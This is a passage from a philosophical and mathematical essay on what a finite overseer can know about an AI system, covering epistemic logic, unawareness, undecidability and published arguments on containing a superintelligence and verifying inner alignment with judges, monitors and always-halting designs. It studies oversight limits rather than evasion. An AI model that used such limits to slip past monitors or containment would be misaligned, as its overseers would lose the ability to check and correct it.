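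Two terabytes can contain all the answers because the answers are not independent of each other. Even if every answer were yes or no, there would be 2^(10⁵⁰⁰⁰) conceivable tables of answers. The weights have at most 2^(16 trillion) settings, so almost none of these tables belongs to a model of this size. The counting argument limits how many answers the overseer can hold explicitly, but it does not rule out knowing all of them implicitly.

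### One law, many instances

A single law can cover infinitely many cases. Anyone who knows that a program never outputs a number above 100 can say, for any input, that the output will not be above 100. If having a method that answers a whole family of questions can count as knowing the answers, as Aaronson suggests, then a finite knower can know infinitely many truths, and the second premise of the counting argument is false.

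I think this objection is right about knowledge in that wider sense, but the pigeonhole argument applies to laws as well as to instances. A memory of B bits can hold any one of at most 2^B collections of laws, so it can distinguish at most 2^B ways for the system to behave.

Some systems also have no convenient law. An overseer of a chip filled with the results of coin tosses, for example, will almost certainly have to store nearly all of its contents. Whatever encoding we use for descriptions, fewer than 1 in 1,000 sequences of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, because there are too few short descriptions. A program's code, by contrast, is always a law that covers its outputs. An overseer with enough memory for the code can store this law, but may still find it hard to tell from the code whether any output exceeds 100.

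### Knowledge as a finite set of sentences

In *Complete Axiomatizations of Finite Syntactic Epistemic States*, Ågotnes and Walicki develop a logic for explicit knowledge under finite memory. They represent what an agent knows at a given time as a list of sentences, one of the methods that Halpern and Pucella compare, but they require the list to be finite. They place no other conditions on the list, so even factivity, the condition that known sentences are true, is an extra requirement.

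Ågotnes and Walicki's language can express that an agent knows at least the sentences in a finite set X, or that it knows at most those sentences. "Knows at least" can be written by listing the sentences in X and stating that the agent knows each one. "Knows at most" means that the agent knows nothing outside X. If the agent's language has infinitely many sentences, "knows" alone cannot express this, because it would take an infinite list of sentences that the agent does not know. Ågotnes and Walicki therefore add "knows at most" as a separate operator.

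They give axioms that prove every formula true in all their models, but they also show that some conclusions follow from infinitely many premises without having a finite proof. Suppose an agent knows the conjunction of any two sentences it knows. If it knows p, it must also know "p and p", "p and (p and p)", and so on forever. So an agent with finite memory can meet this condition only by knowing nothing. No finite proof can reach this conclusion, because a proof uses only finitely many instances of the condition, and an agent that knows something can satisfy those.

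Likewise, a finite agent can satisfy positive introspection only if it knows nothing. If it knew p, it would have to know that it knows p, know that it knows this, and so on. No finite agent can satisfy negative introspection, because there are always infinitely many sentences it does not know, and it would have to store a further sentence about each.

One form of closure under consequence is less demanding. If an agent stores "p" and "if p then q", it can add "q". This process must end, because each new sentence was already part of a stored one. Ågotnes and Walicki prove that their system remains complete in the first, weaker sense when they add this rule. A finite overseer can therefore add sentences that are parts of those it already stores, but it cannot keep building longer ones. It also doesn't need to store an answer to every question about its own knowledge, because it can search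 its list when someone asks.

### Facts that nobody can name

The counting argument shows that a finite knower misses some truths, but does not identify them. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, explains why the knower cannot identify them either. I can know that there is a fact I do not know, just as I can know that someone is in the Library of Congress without knowing who. But I cannot name such a fact, because that would mean knowing a Church–Fitch conjunction about myself. Somebody else may be able to name one for me, but nobody can give an example of a fact that nobody knows, even though there are such facts. Rescher calls predicates like "is a fact that nobody knows" "vagrant".

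To show that there are facts nobody knows, he starts with individual knowers. If one person does not know F₁ and another does not know F₂, neither knows "F₁ and F₂", and we can add to this conjunction a fact that each further person does not know. The counting argument shows that every finite knower misses some fact, at least if we mean explicit knowledge. The conjunction argument would fail if an infinite knower knew everything, because there would be no missing fact to add for it.

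Although nobody knows the conjunction, the two people can learn it by comparing notes if the first knows F₂ and the second knows F₁. To show that some truths would remain unknown even after everyone pooled their knowledge, we have to apply the counting argument to their combined memory, which is still finite.

The model's prompts provide a similar example. People and machines will write out only a tiny fraction of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, so there are some that nobody will ever write out. Nobody can write one of these out as an example, but we can describe one as "the first prompt in dictionary order that nobody ever writes out". This description fits exactly one prompt, but it does not tell us what that prompt contains.

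Rescher also argues that we cannot measure how much we do not know in the way we can count the empty squares in a crossword. He makes an exception for finite fields, such as the contents of Boston's 1995 telephone directory, if we leave out how the entries relate to other things. The answers of a frozen model are another finite field. An overseer that has run a million different prompts of 1,000 tokens can calculate exactly how many answers its records lack.

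Questions are easier to name than facts. Anyone can ask what the memory cell held before the machine was destroyed, and may be confident that nobody will ever find out. Rescher, however, thinks nobody can identify a scientific question that will never be answered, because nobody can foresee the concepts of future science. Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, notices an apparent contradiction, since Rescher also claims that science can never settle whether such questions exist, and this seems to identify one. Rescher's reason has less force for the memory cell, where the obstacle is a lost physical trace. He himself says that the writing on a burned page is irretrievable once its ashes are scattered.

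### Is there a set of all truths?

Patrick Grim, a philosopher, argues that the truths do not even form a set. Plantinga and Grim (1993), in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, debate his argument, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a set T of all truths, and choose any truth in it.
2. For each subset of T, there is a truth about whether the chosen truth belongs to that subset. Different subsets give different truths.
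3. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. But every set has more subsets than members, so there are more truths than T contains, which contradicts the first step.

The fourth step uses a theorem by Georg Cantor. Suppose someone could pair each truth with a subset of T and leave no subset unpaired. The truths that do not belong to the subset they are paired with form a subset of their own, so some truth d is paired with it. Then d belongs to this subset if and only if it does not, which is impossible, so no such pairing exists.

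Grim concludes that no omniscient being can exist, because the things it knew would form a set of all truths, and there is no such set. This conclusion does not depend on finite memory. Alvin Plantinga agrees that the set does not exist, but denies that omniscience requires it. We can say that every proposition is either true or not true without gathering the propositions into a set, and we can likewise say that a being knows every true proposition.

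Grim replies with a version of the argument about properties instead of sets. It assumes that however we pair things with properties, there is a further property of lacking the property one is paired with. Plantinga rejects this assumption because in some cases that would be the property of not applying to itself, which is known to cause paradoxes. Grim thinks the assumption is harder to give up than Plantinga suggests. But in *The Being That Knew Too Much*, his later defence of four arguments against omniscience, he grants that the Cantorian one has "a more complicated status" than the others.

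Plantinga's first reply seems to me enough to defend the claim that an overseer can know any given fact, because that claim does not mention a set of facts. Anyone who wants a set can fix a language. The finite sentences in a finite alphabet form a set, because we can list them by length and then alphabetically, and the true ones form a subset. Grim's second step then fails, because there are more sets of sentences than sentences to describe them. It also fails in the partition model. Statements about which truths belong to which sets hold in every state of the three-bit system, so they all correspond to the same event, and the system still has exactly 128 true events.

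In *Plenum Theory*, Rescher and Grim accept that there is no set of all facts, but try to make sense of a looser totality, which they call a plenum. A plenum contains a separate member for every collection of its members, so it cannot be finite. In *Reification Fallacies and Inappropriate Totalities*, Rescher rejects the idea of one "cosmic fact" that encompasses all facts about the world. Such a fact would have to include itself, and he argues that we cannot introduce something by a definition that assumes we have already identified it.

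A small system can have a harmless version of the cosmic fact. If the three bits are 101, every other true statement about their values follows from that fact. We can identify it by reading the bits, without first referring to the totality of facts. "Every fact about the system" then has a clear meaning, as long as we have specified which states and statements we mean.

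## Whether an overseer can know that its knowledge is complete

An overseer can know every fact on a list without knowing that it does. Suppose an auditor has checked the balances of all ten of a company's bank accounts but does not know how many accounts the company has. She knows every balance, but she does not know that she does, because for all she knows there is an eleventh account.

To know that its knowledge is complete, an overseer must know that it has the answer to each question it has considered and that there are no other relevant questions. The auditor fails the second condition because she cannot rule out another relevant question. An overseer can fail the first even when there is only one question and it has the answer, because it may not know that it knows the answer.

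### A gauge without markings

Williamson's best-known argument against positive introspection, or the KK principle (if Kp, then KKp), concerns quantities we can observe only roughly.

Suppose an overseer reads the pressure in a tank from an unmarked dial. The pressure is always a whole number of units, and the overseer can judge it to within one unit. The actual pressure is 17, so for all the overseer knows it is 16, 17 or 18. The tank is safe if the pressure is below 19.

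All three possible values are safe, so the overseer knows that the tank is safe. If the pressure were 18, however, the overseer could not rule out 19, which is unsafe, so it would not know that the tank is safe. At 17, the overseer cannot rule out 18, so it does not know that it knows the tank is safe.

An overseer can gain this further knowledge by making a weaker claim, or by having more room to spare. This table shows what it knows when the pressure is 17:

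| Claim about the pressure | Knows it | Knows that it knows it | Knows that it knows that it knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 16 and 18 | yes | no | no |
| Between 15 and 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Between 14 and 20 | yes | yes | yes |

Each extra level of knowledge requires one more unit of clearance on each side. If the pressure were 16 or less, the overseer would know that it knows the tank is safe.

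The overseer knows that the pressure is between 16 and 18 only when the pressure is exactly 17. If 16, 17 and 18 are equally likely on its evidence, the probability that it knows this is 1 in 3. On a larger dial that it could judge only to within 50 units, the probability would be 1 in 101. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) shows that someone can know a fact while the probability, on their own evidence, that they know it is as close to zero as we like.

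Negative introspection also fails here. When the pressure is 18, the overseer does not know that the tank is safe. But it cannot rule out a pressure of 17, at which it would know that the tank is safe, so it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

The two failures are connected, because negative introspection implies positive introspection, given factivity and closure. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) contains a proof. Suppose the overseer knows p. By factivity, it does not know that it doesn't know p, and by negative introspection it knows this. It also knows that if it did not know p, it would know that it did not know p. By closure, it knows that it knows p. So if positive introspection fails for an overseer of this kind, negative introspection must also fail for some proposition.

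### The argument from a known margin for error

Williamson's argument derives a contradiction from positive introspection and the overseer's knowledge of its own eyesight:

1. The overseer knows that the pressure is not 0, because the needle is plainly far from there.
2. It knows its margin for error. That is, for every value i, it knows that if it knows that the pressure is not i, then the pressure is not i + 1.
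3. By positive introspection, it knows that it knows that the pressure is not 0.
4. By closure, from steps 2 and 3, it knows that the pressure is not 1.
5. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for 1, 2, 3 and so on, we find that it knows that the pressure is not 17.
6. The pressure is 17, so step 5 contradicts factivity.

Williamson concludes that positive introspection is false. He supports the key premise, step 2, with a safety condition on knowledge. Someone knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it in a very similar case. Suppose the pressure is 17 and the overseer believes it is not 16. Had the pressure been 16, the overseer would have noticed no difference and held the same belief, which would then have been false. So if the pressure is 17, the overseer does not know that it is not 16. The overseer can work out this conditional for itself, and so can know it.

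Because this result might depend on the model's simplicity, Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* considers a much wider class of models, in which someone looks at an unmarked, one-handed clock and may be unsure how good their eyesight is. He assumes that the models are symmetric across all positions on the clock face, and that distant positions are no harder to tell apart than near ones. The observer can rule out at least one position, but cannot detect a small enough rotation of the hand.

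If we repeat an undetectable rotation often enough, the hand reaches a position that the observer can rule out. But if positive introspection held, an observer who could not rule out any single step could not rule out the final position either, contradicting this. In models with this symmetry, positive introspection would mean that the observer would have to know either the hand's exact position or nothing about it. More careful reasoning would not help, because the observers in these models already know every consequence of what they know.

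### Defending positive introspection

Hintikka defended positive introspection for a very strong concept of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, this concept requires evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give the knower a reason to stop believing. Evidence that left open whether one knows would not be conclusive in this sense. The defence is consistent, but under this concept an overseer reading the dial by eye would know very little, since a closer look can correct almost any such reading.

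Other philosophers reject the safety condition. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine a man drinking pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass. They think he knows that his water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong. Even if they are right, safety is still a reasonable condition on judgements by eye, where the evidence is almost the same in neighbouring cases.

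The condition is also less well supported when the quantity could not easily have been different. In *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, Mahtani (2008) argues that the case for a margin for error fails if the value is the same in all similar cases. This might apply to an overseer that estimates the thickness of a steel wall by eye, if the wall could hardly have been thicker or thinner.

A different objection concerns the repetition in step 5. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that a margin for error applies only to what someone learns from an inexact observation. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* illustrates this with a truthful oracle. Suppose the pressure is 17 and an oracle tells the overseer that it is not between 0 and 16. The overseer can then know that the pressure is not 16. The margin for error does not apply to what the oracle says or, on Cohen's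 view, to the conclusion in step 4, which the overseer reaches by reasoning. The overseer can use its knowledge of the margin at most once after each observation, so the argument stops after one round.

In the simple model of the dial, even one round of the argument gives the overseer too much knowledge. The overseer starts out knowing that the pressure is neither 15 nor 19. With positive introspection, and with the margin applied once to each end of the range, it could conclude that the pressure is neither 16 nor 18, and so must be exactly 17. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* avoids this result by rejecting step 2 as a general principle about knowledge. On its account, an overseer can know what it knows after looking at the dial, but it cannot always know in advance what it will learn by looking. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) also finds the fault in the key premise, arguing that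 it is ambiguous and does not support the argument when properly stated.

Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker base their defence on the flow of information under normal conditions. Suppose that, in normal conditions, the overseer is in a certain visual state only when the pressure is between 16 and 18. Then, in normal conditions, this state carries the information that the pressure is in that range. They argue that it also carries the information that the overseer knows this. Williamson objects that what counts as normal can vary.

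The defence works better for a digital gauge. Suppose the gauge displays "17", the overseer reads the digits perfectly, and the display is never wrong by more than one unit. The overseer's knowledge of the pressure then depends only on the number displayed. The readings partition the possible situations, so both introspection principles hold, and the overseer knows that it knows that the tank is safe. Positive introspection can therefore hold even when measurement is imprecise. The dial poses a problem because the overseer cannot tell exactly which reading it has.

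### Knowing that one does not know everything

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, concludes that a rational agent "cannot know if she knows everything or not". The proof assumes factivity and monotonicity, which is closure stated for events: if every state in event E is also in event F, then an agent that knows E knows F. Write Ω for the event that contains every state. Ω is trivially true, like "either it is raining or it is not". Rathke's theorem is that an agent never knows that it does not know Ω:

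1. Suppose the agent knows that it does not know Ω.
2. By factivity, it does not know Ω.
3. Every event implies Ω, including the event that the agent does not know Ω. So by monotonicity, the agent knows Ω.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

This is the Church–Fitch argument with Ω in place of p. Ω is true in every state, so "Ω, and the agent does not know Ω" is the same event as "the agent does not know Ω".

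A monitor that can be off illustrates the theorem. When it is off, it knows nothing, not even Ω, so it cannot know that it is off. Once it is running again, it may infer from a gap in its log that it was off earlier. Rathke similarly shows that an agent can learn that it did not know everything before.

However, the theorem leaves open whether an agent can know that it does know Ω. A running monitor may know that it is running, and so know that it knows Ω. Rathke points out that an agent learns nothing by reflecting on its failure to know Ω, whether or not it ever fails, and infers that the agent cannot tell whether it ever fails. Rathke overlooks what the agent can learn by reflecting on its success.

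Knowing Ω is also far less than knowing everything. In the partition model, even an overseer that sees nothing knows Ω, so "the overseer does not know Ω" is an impossible event. Factivity already implies that nobody knows an impossible event, so the theorem adds nothing to factivity in this model.

If "everything" means every true event, the three-bit system provides counterexamples to both halves of Rathke's conclusion. In each of the eight states, the overseer that sees all three bits knows every true event. "This overseer knows every true event" therefore holds in every state, so the overseer knows it. In each state, the overseer that sees only two bits misses some true event, and it knows that it does. Both overseers satisfy factivity and monotonicity.

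### Questions that an overseer cannot frame

The overseer that sees all three bits knows that nothing is missing because the model assumes that the system has only three bits. A real overseer may never have thought of some feature of a system, or may lack the concept needed to ask about it. Economists call this unawareness. It violates negative introspection, the principle that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. The engineer who has never thought of a certain kind of failure does not know whether it can happen, and does not know that she lacks this knowledge.

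But a failure of negative introspection is not enough for unawareness. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) adapts an example from Sherlock Holmes in which a dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a dog. Neither animal made a sound, so there was no intruder, but Watson does not draw this conclusion. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, because he has not ruled out the situation in which the dog barked and alerted him. But if we define unawareness as a lack of knowledge at every level, Watson is aware of exactly which event he is unaware of. This seems wrong, because people can know that they are unaware of something, but not what it is.

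Dekel and colleagues therefore propose three conditions:

- An overseer that is unaware of an event does not know the event, and does not know that it does not know it.
- An overseer never knows, of a particular event, that it is unaware of that event.
- An overseer that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then prove that an overseer that is unaware of some event E does not know Ω. Such an overseer is also unaware of being unaware of E, so it does not know the event "the overseer does not know that it is unaware of E". But no overseer ever knows that it is unaware of E, so this event is true in every state and is therefore the same event as Ω.

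In the partition model every overseer knows Ω, so no overseer can be unaware of anything. If we no longer assume that overseers know Ω but keep monotonicity, an overseer that is unaware of one event knows nothing. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, accepts that unaware agents do not always know Ω, and the 2026 theorem allows for this. But that theorem also assumes monotonicity, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing, like the monitor when it is off, whereas an engineer who has overlooked one kind of failure still knows other things.

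Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how the overseer thinks it might be. An overseer that is unaware of something should have less complete descriptions, in which some statements are neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) generalises the standard model by using several sets of states, with richer or poorer vocabularies. Its model can represent several people who are unaware of different things. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses states that leave some matters open.

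Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the 1998 proof applies the three conditions to every state, including states included only to represent what someone considers possible. They construct a standard model with real unawareness in which the conditions hold in the actual state but fail in some others.

But Fritz and Lederman also prove a new negative result. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "p and q" is aware of p and of q, and that anyone who is aware of "not p" is aware of p. In a standard model, someone who is aware of at least one event, E, is then aware of every event. E is the same event as "E and Ω", where Ω is the event that holds in every state, so they are aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the impossible event, so they are also aware of the impossible event. The impossible event is the same as "the impossible event and F" for any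 event F, so they are aware of F too.

Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that standard models may be adequate for two of these. The assumption about "p and q" is most plausible for having the concepts, since nobody can think of a conjunction without the concepts in both halves. So the newer models are the safer choice for an overseer that lacks a concept.

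### Complete relative to a list

Suppose two overseers see only the first two bits of the three-bit system. One has the concept of the third bit and knows that its knowledge is incomplete. The other has a vocabulary for only two bits. It can answer every question it can frame, and it may know that it can, but it would be wrong to conclude that it knows everything about the system. Asking it what it has missed would not reveal the third bit.

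Both overseers can truthfully say that they know whether the first bit is 1 and whether the second bit is 1. Their knowledge is complete relative to a stated list of questions, and discovering a third bit does not refute that. If the list is finite and an overseer knows, for each question, that it knows the answer, then closure lets it know that it knows every answer on the list. An overseer that relies on something like the unmarked dial also needs enough clearance on each question. Checking that the records contain an answer to every question is easier, but a recorded answer may be false.

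An overseer can know that its knowledge is complete without qualification only if it also knows that no relevant question is missing from the list. The auditor could ask the bank for a full list of accounts, but she would then depend on that list being complete. For most systems, the overseer would have to rule out features that it has no concept of. Under the conditions that Dekel and colleagues propose, it cannot know that it is unaware of a particular feature. It may still have good reason to think that such features exist, for instance if every earlier version of its list turned out to need more questions, but it would not learn from this which question to add.

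## Facts that no general procedure can decide

An overseer may have a complete list of questions about a system and still lack a method for answering them. Computer scientists call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The best-known example is whether a given program, run on some input with no limit on memory or time, ever halts. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who later found the knowability argument, independently showed that no algorithm can answer this for all programs and inputs.

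### The halting theorem

Suppose there were an algorithm H that always answered correctly. Given the text of any program and any input, H would finish in a finite time and report either "halts" or "runs forever". We could then use H to write a new program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input and works as follows:

1. D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
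2. If H reports "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H reports "runs forever", D stops.

D can be run on its own text. If H reports that D halts on this input, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

Real checkers can avoid error by sometimes giving no answer. Suppose H is never wrong but may run forever without answering. It cannot answer about D, because either answer would be false, so D runs forever waiting for H's answer. Anyone who knows that H is never wrong can work out that D runs forever, even though H cannot report it.

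Confirming that a program runs forever is harder than confirming that it halts. If it halts, we can find out by running it for long enough, but we need a proof to confirm that it never will.

### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program depends only on its input–output behaviour, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

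No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever output a number above 100. For any program M and input w, we can write a program N that runs M on w, discards anything M outputs, and outputs 101 if M halts. N outputs a number above 100 exactly when M halts on w. An algorithm that could decide this for all programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

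*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general proof, which changes only the last step. Consider a silent program, one that never halts or outputs anything. If it has the property, choose a program Q that lacks it; otherwise, choose a Q that has it. Let N be a program that runs M on w and then, if M halts, does whatever Q would do with N's input. N behaves like Q if M halts on w and like the silent program if it doesn't, so anyone who could tell whether N has the property could tell whether M halts on w.

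Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether line 40 contains a loop. It also may not cover everything people want to know about an AI system. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Some traits depend on more than input and output. For example, the instruction "open the valve" may be harmless in a simulator and deadly in a chemical plant.

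### One method for all programs, or one program

Both theorems show that every algorithm fails on some program, but no single program makes every algorithm fail. A given program either halts on a given input or runs forever, so either the algorithm that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is right about that case.

A correct answer from a trivial algorithm is no more knowledge than a lucky guess. To know the answer, an overseer needs a reason to accept it, such as a proof. Undecidability does not show that a particular program lacks such a proof. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this point by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous"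 and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

People can settle individual cases of an undecidable problem, as the search for busy beavers shows. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape for memory. Among the machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. When Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) wrote *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the record holder among five-state machines halted after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others ever halted. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that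 the record holder is a busy beaver.

### Gödel's theorem and an unprovable fact about one program

To find a fact about one program that a knower can never establish, we have to specify the knower's methods. In Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, the methods are those of a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. If such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

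Another self-defeating program provides an example. Let F be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems about which programs halt are all true. Let G be a program that searches through all the proofs in F and halts if it finds a proof that G never halts. (A standard technique gives a program access to its own text.) If G found this proof, it would halt, and F would have proved something false. So G never finds the proof and never halts, and F cannot prove that it never halts. F cannot prove that G halts either, because that is false.

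F cannot prove that G never halts, but we have just established it, assuming that F proves only truths about halting. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what F can prove about its own reliability. If we add the statement that G never halts to F as a new axiom, the stronger system proves it immediately, but there will be another non-halting program for which it has no such proof.

To show that an overseer can never know that G runs forever, we must also assume that the overseer can know only what F proves. This might be true of a machine that accepts only proofs in F, but it is much harder to defend for a team of people who can examine F, decide that it is reliable, and adopt new axioms. To show that no one could ever know this fact, we would need a single formal system that limits what every possible knower can know.

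### Chaitin's theorem

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published an incompleteness theorem in which the limit on what can be proved depends on the size of the axioms. In a fixed programming language, a description of a string is any program that outputs it. Chaitin's theorem states that for any consistent set of axioms there is a threshold such that, for every n above it, the axioms cannot prove that any particular string has no description shorter than n bits. Vassilev (2025) reproduces the argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*.

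Suppose an overseer's axioms, the program that checks its proofs, and some instructions for searching through proofs take up 10,000 bits in total. A program could use these to search for a proof that some string has no description shorter than 10,100 bits, and output the first string for which it finds one. Writing the number 10,100 takes 14 bits, so this program is only about 10,014 bits long. If it found such a proof, the program itself would be a description of the string shorter than 10,100 bits, so the proved statement would be false. If the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists for any string.

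But almost every long string lacks such a description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Among strings of 10,200 bits, fewer than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ have a description shorter than 10,100 bits. If an overseer fills a chip with the results of 10,200 coin tosses, the overseer can be almost certain that no program shorter than 10,100 bits outputs the chip's contents, but cannot prove it. Philosophers disagree about whether very high probability alone can be enough for knowledge.

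This barrier does not exist below the threshold. The axioms may be enough to determine what every very short program does, and so to prove, for each of infinitely many strings, that none of those programs outputs it. An overseer can also raise the threshold by adding axioms. It could add the truth about its chip, but that axiom would have to identify the chip's contents, which would take at least 10,100 bits. Chaitin's theorem therefore limits an overseer with finite memory even if it has unlimited time, and the unprovable facts are about ordinary finite strings.

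### Containing a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any person. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They construct a program that runs any chosen program T on an input and then performs a harmful action. T is isolated from the outside world and harms nobody, so the combined program does harm exactly when T halts.

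Their conclusion that nobody can contain a superintelligence needs further assumptions. They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when its program would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes a harmful operation. These abilities are not enough for the proof, because a machine with both might run whatever program it receives and light a lamp if the program halts, without ever using the harmful operation. The proof applies only to a machine that would, on suitable inputs, run T and then do harm if T halts.

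It may be possible to contain even such a machine without predicting what it will do. In Alfonseca and colleagues' construction, a monitor could let T run, without first determining whether it halts, and block the harmful action if the program ever reached it. The monitor would have to identify the action as harmful, which is easy in the proof because the action has a label. This might be very hard in practice, but that difficulty does not come from the halting theorem.

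CSER also objects that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, but people choose which steps to carry out for reasons, and being able to run any program does not make them unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues expect designers to propose restricted programs, and respond that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

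This is a serious practical problem, because a proof about such a system would have to cover an enormous range of situations. But computability theory does not imply that the proof is impossible, since programmers can use a general-purpose language to write programs that are easy to verify. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people are justifiably confident in using smartphones without proof that they are absolutely safe. They say that computability theory cannot settle whether similar confidence in a superintelligence would be justified.

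### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

Alfonseca and colleagues infer that anyone who decides whether machines are harmful must accept an error rate that may be tiny but is never zero. A checker can avoid errors if it may answer "don't know", like the algorithmic knowers that Halpern and Pucella describe. If the checker makes no mistakes, a company that runs only the programs it marks "safe" will never run an unsafe one, but the company will also block some harmless programs.

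A checker that always returns "don't know" makes no mistakes but is useless. Better checkers exist, but none can decide every case. If a program counts as safe when it never outputs a number above 100, then every error-free checker fails to approve infinitely many safe programs. If a checker missed only finitely many, we could approve those too by adding them to a list of exceptions. We could also expose every unsafe program by running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Together, these methods would decide whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

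The loss may be smaller than this suggests. If a program never outputs a number above 100, adding a filter that blocks such numbers leaves its behaviour unchanged and makes it easy to prove safe. A developer whose safe program gets the answer "don't know" can therefore submit the filtered version instead.

A filter on outputs cannot ensure that a program answers every input, because a missing answer leaves nothing to filter. Suppose an error-free checker approves only programs that answer every whole number with a whole number. If the approved programs are listed as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, a new program can take any input n, run pₙ on n and add 1 to the result. The new program always answers, but its answer to each n differs from that of pₙ, so no approved program behaves like it. Designers who use only programs verified to answer every input must therefore give up some useful behaviour, though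 possibly none that they want.

### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorems to inner alignment, meaning whether an AI system really implements the objective its designers specified. Melo and colleagues assume that a program called a judge can approve or reject any single output, given the input, and show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether the judge would approve all the model's outputs. Any proposed verifier fails on a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier reports. The result is a case of Rice's theorem, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems.

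Melo and colleagues propose building systems that are aligned by design instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Starting from a finite set of models and operations with proven properties, designers can build an unlimited number of systems that also have those properties. They particularly recommend systems that always halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input is L bits long, a verifier could check all 2ᴸ inputs, though this is usually impractical. Running the judge on each output and replacing any rejected output with one that the judge approves takes less computation. This works even without a limit on the inputs, as long as the model and the judge always halt, but designers still need a judge that captures what people want.

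Guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable if the system has finitely many possible inputs, but not in general. Melo and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that guaranteed halting is enough. For any program T, we can write a program that, on input k, runs T for k steps and outputs 101 if T has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, and it outputs a number above 100 for some input if and only if T eventually stops. A procedure that could decide whether any given always-halting program ever outputs a number above 100 would therefore solve the halting problem.

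A fixed cap on running time avoids this problem. A program that must stop within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols of its input, so a verifier has only finitely many cases to check. The program in the counterexample has no fixed cap, because it runs longer when k is larger.

The guarantee can also fail when designers build a larger system out of parts that halt. A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens always halts, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They also suggest an objective with a penalty that grows over time, which they say would guarantee halting. The counter does guarantee it, but the penalty works only if the system pursues the objective, and whether it does is the question of inner alignment.

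### Finite computers

Melo and colleagues also discuss the objection that real computers have finite memory, so the halting theorem does not apply to them. A deterministic computer with M bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ᴹ states. If it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have repeated a state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore decide whether it halts.

Melo and colleagues reply that the checker would need a much larger computer, and that checking this computer would take a larger one still. They overstate the memory needed. To check a computer with M bits of memory, the checker needs about M bits to simulate it and about M more to count up to 2ᴹ steps, or roughly twice the memory. The greater obstacle is time, because even a memory of 1,000 bits can require up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. But they are right that a computer can never use this method to check another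 of its own size. This limit is also why the self-defeating program does not refute the method, since that program contains the checker and is therefore too large for the checker to cover.

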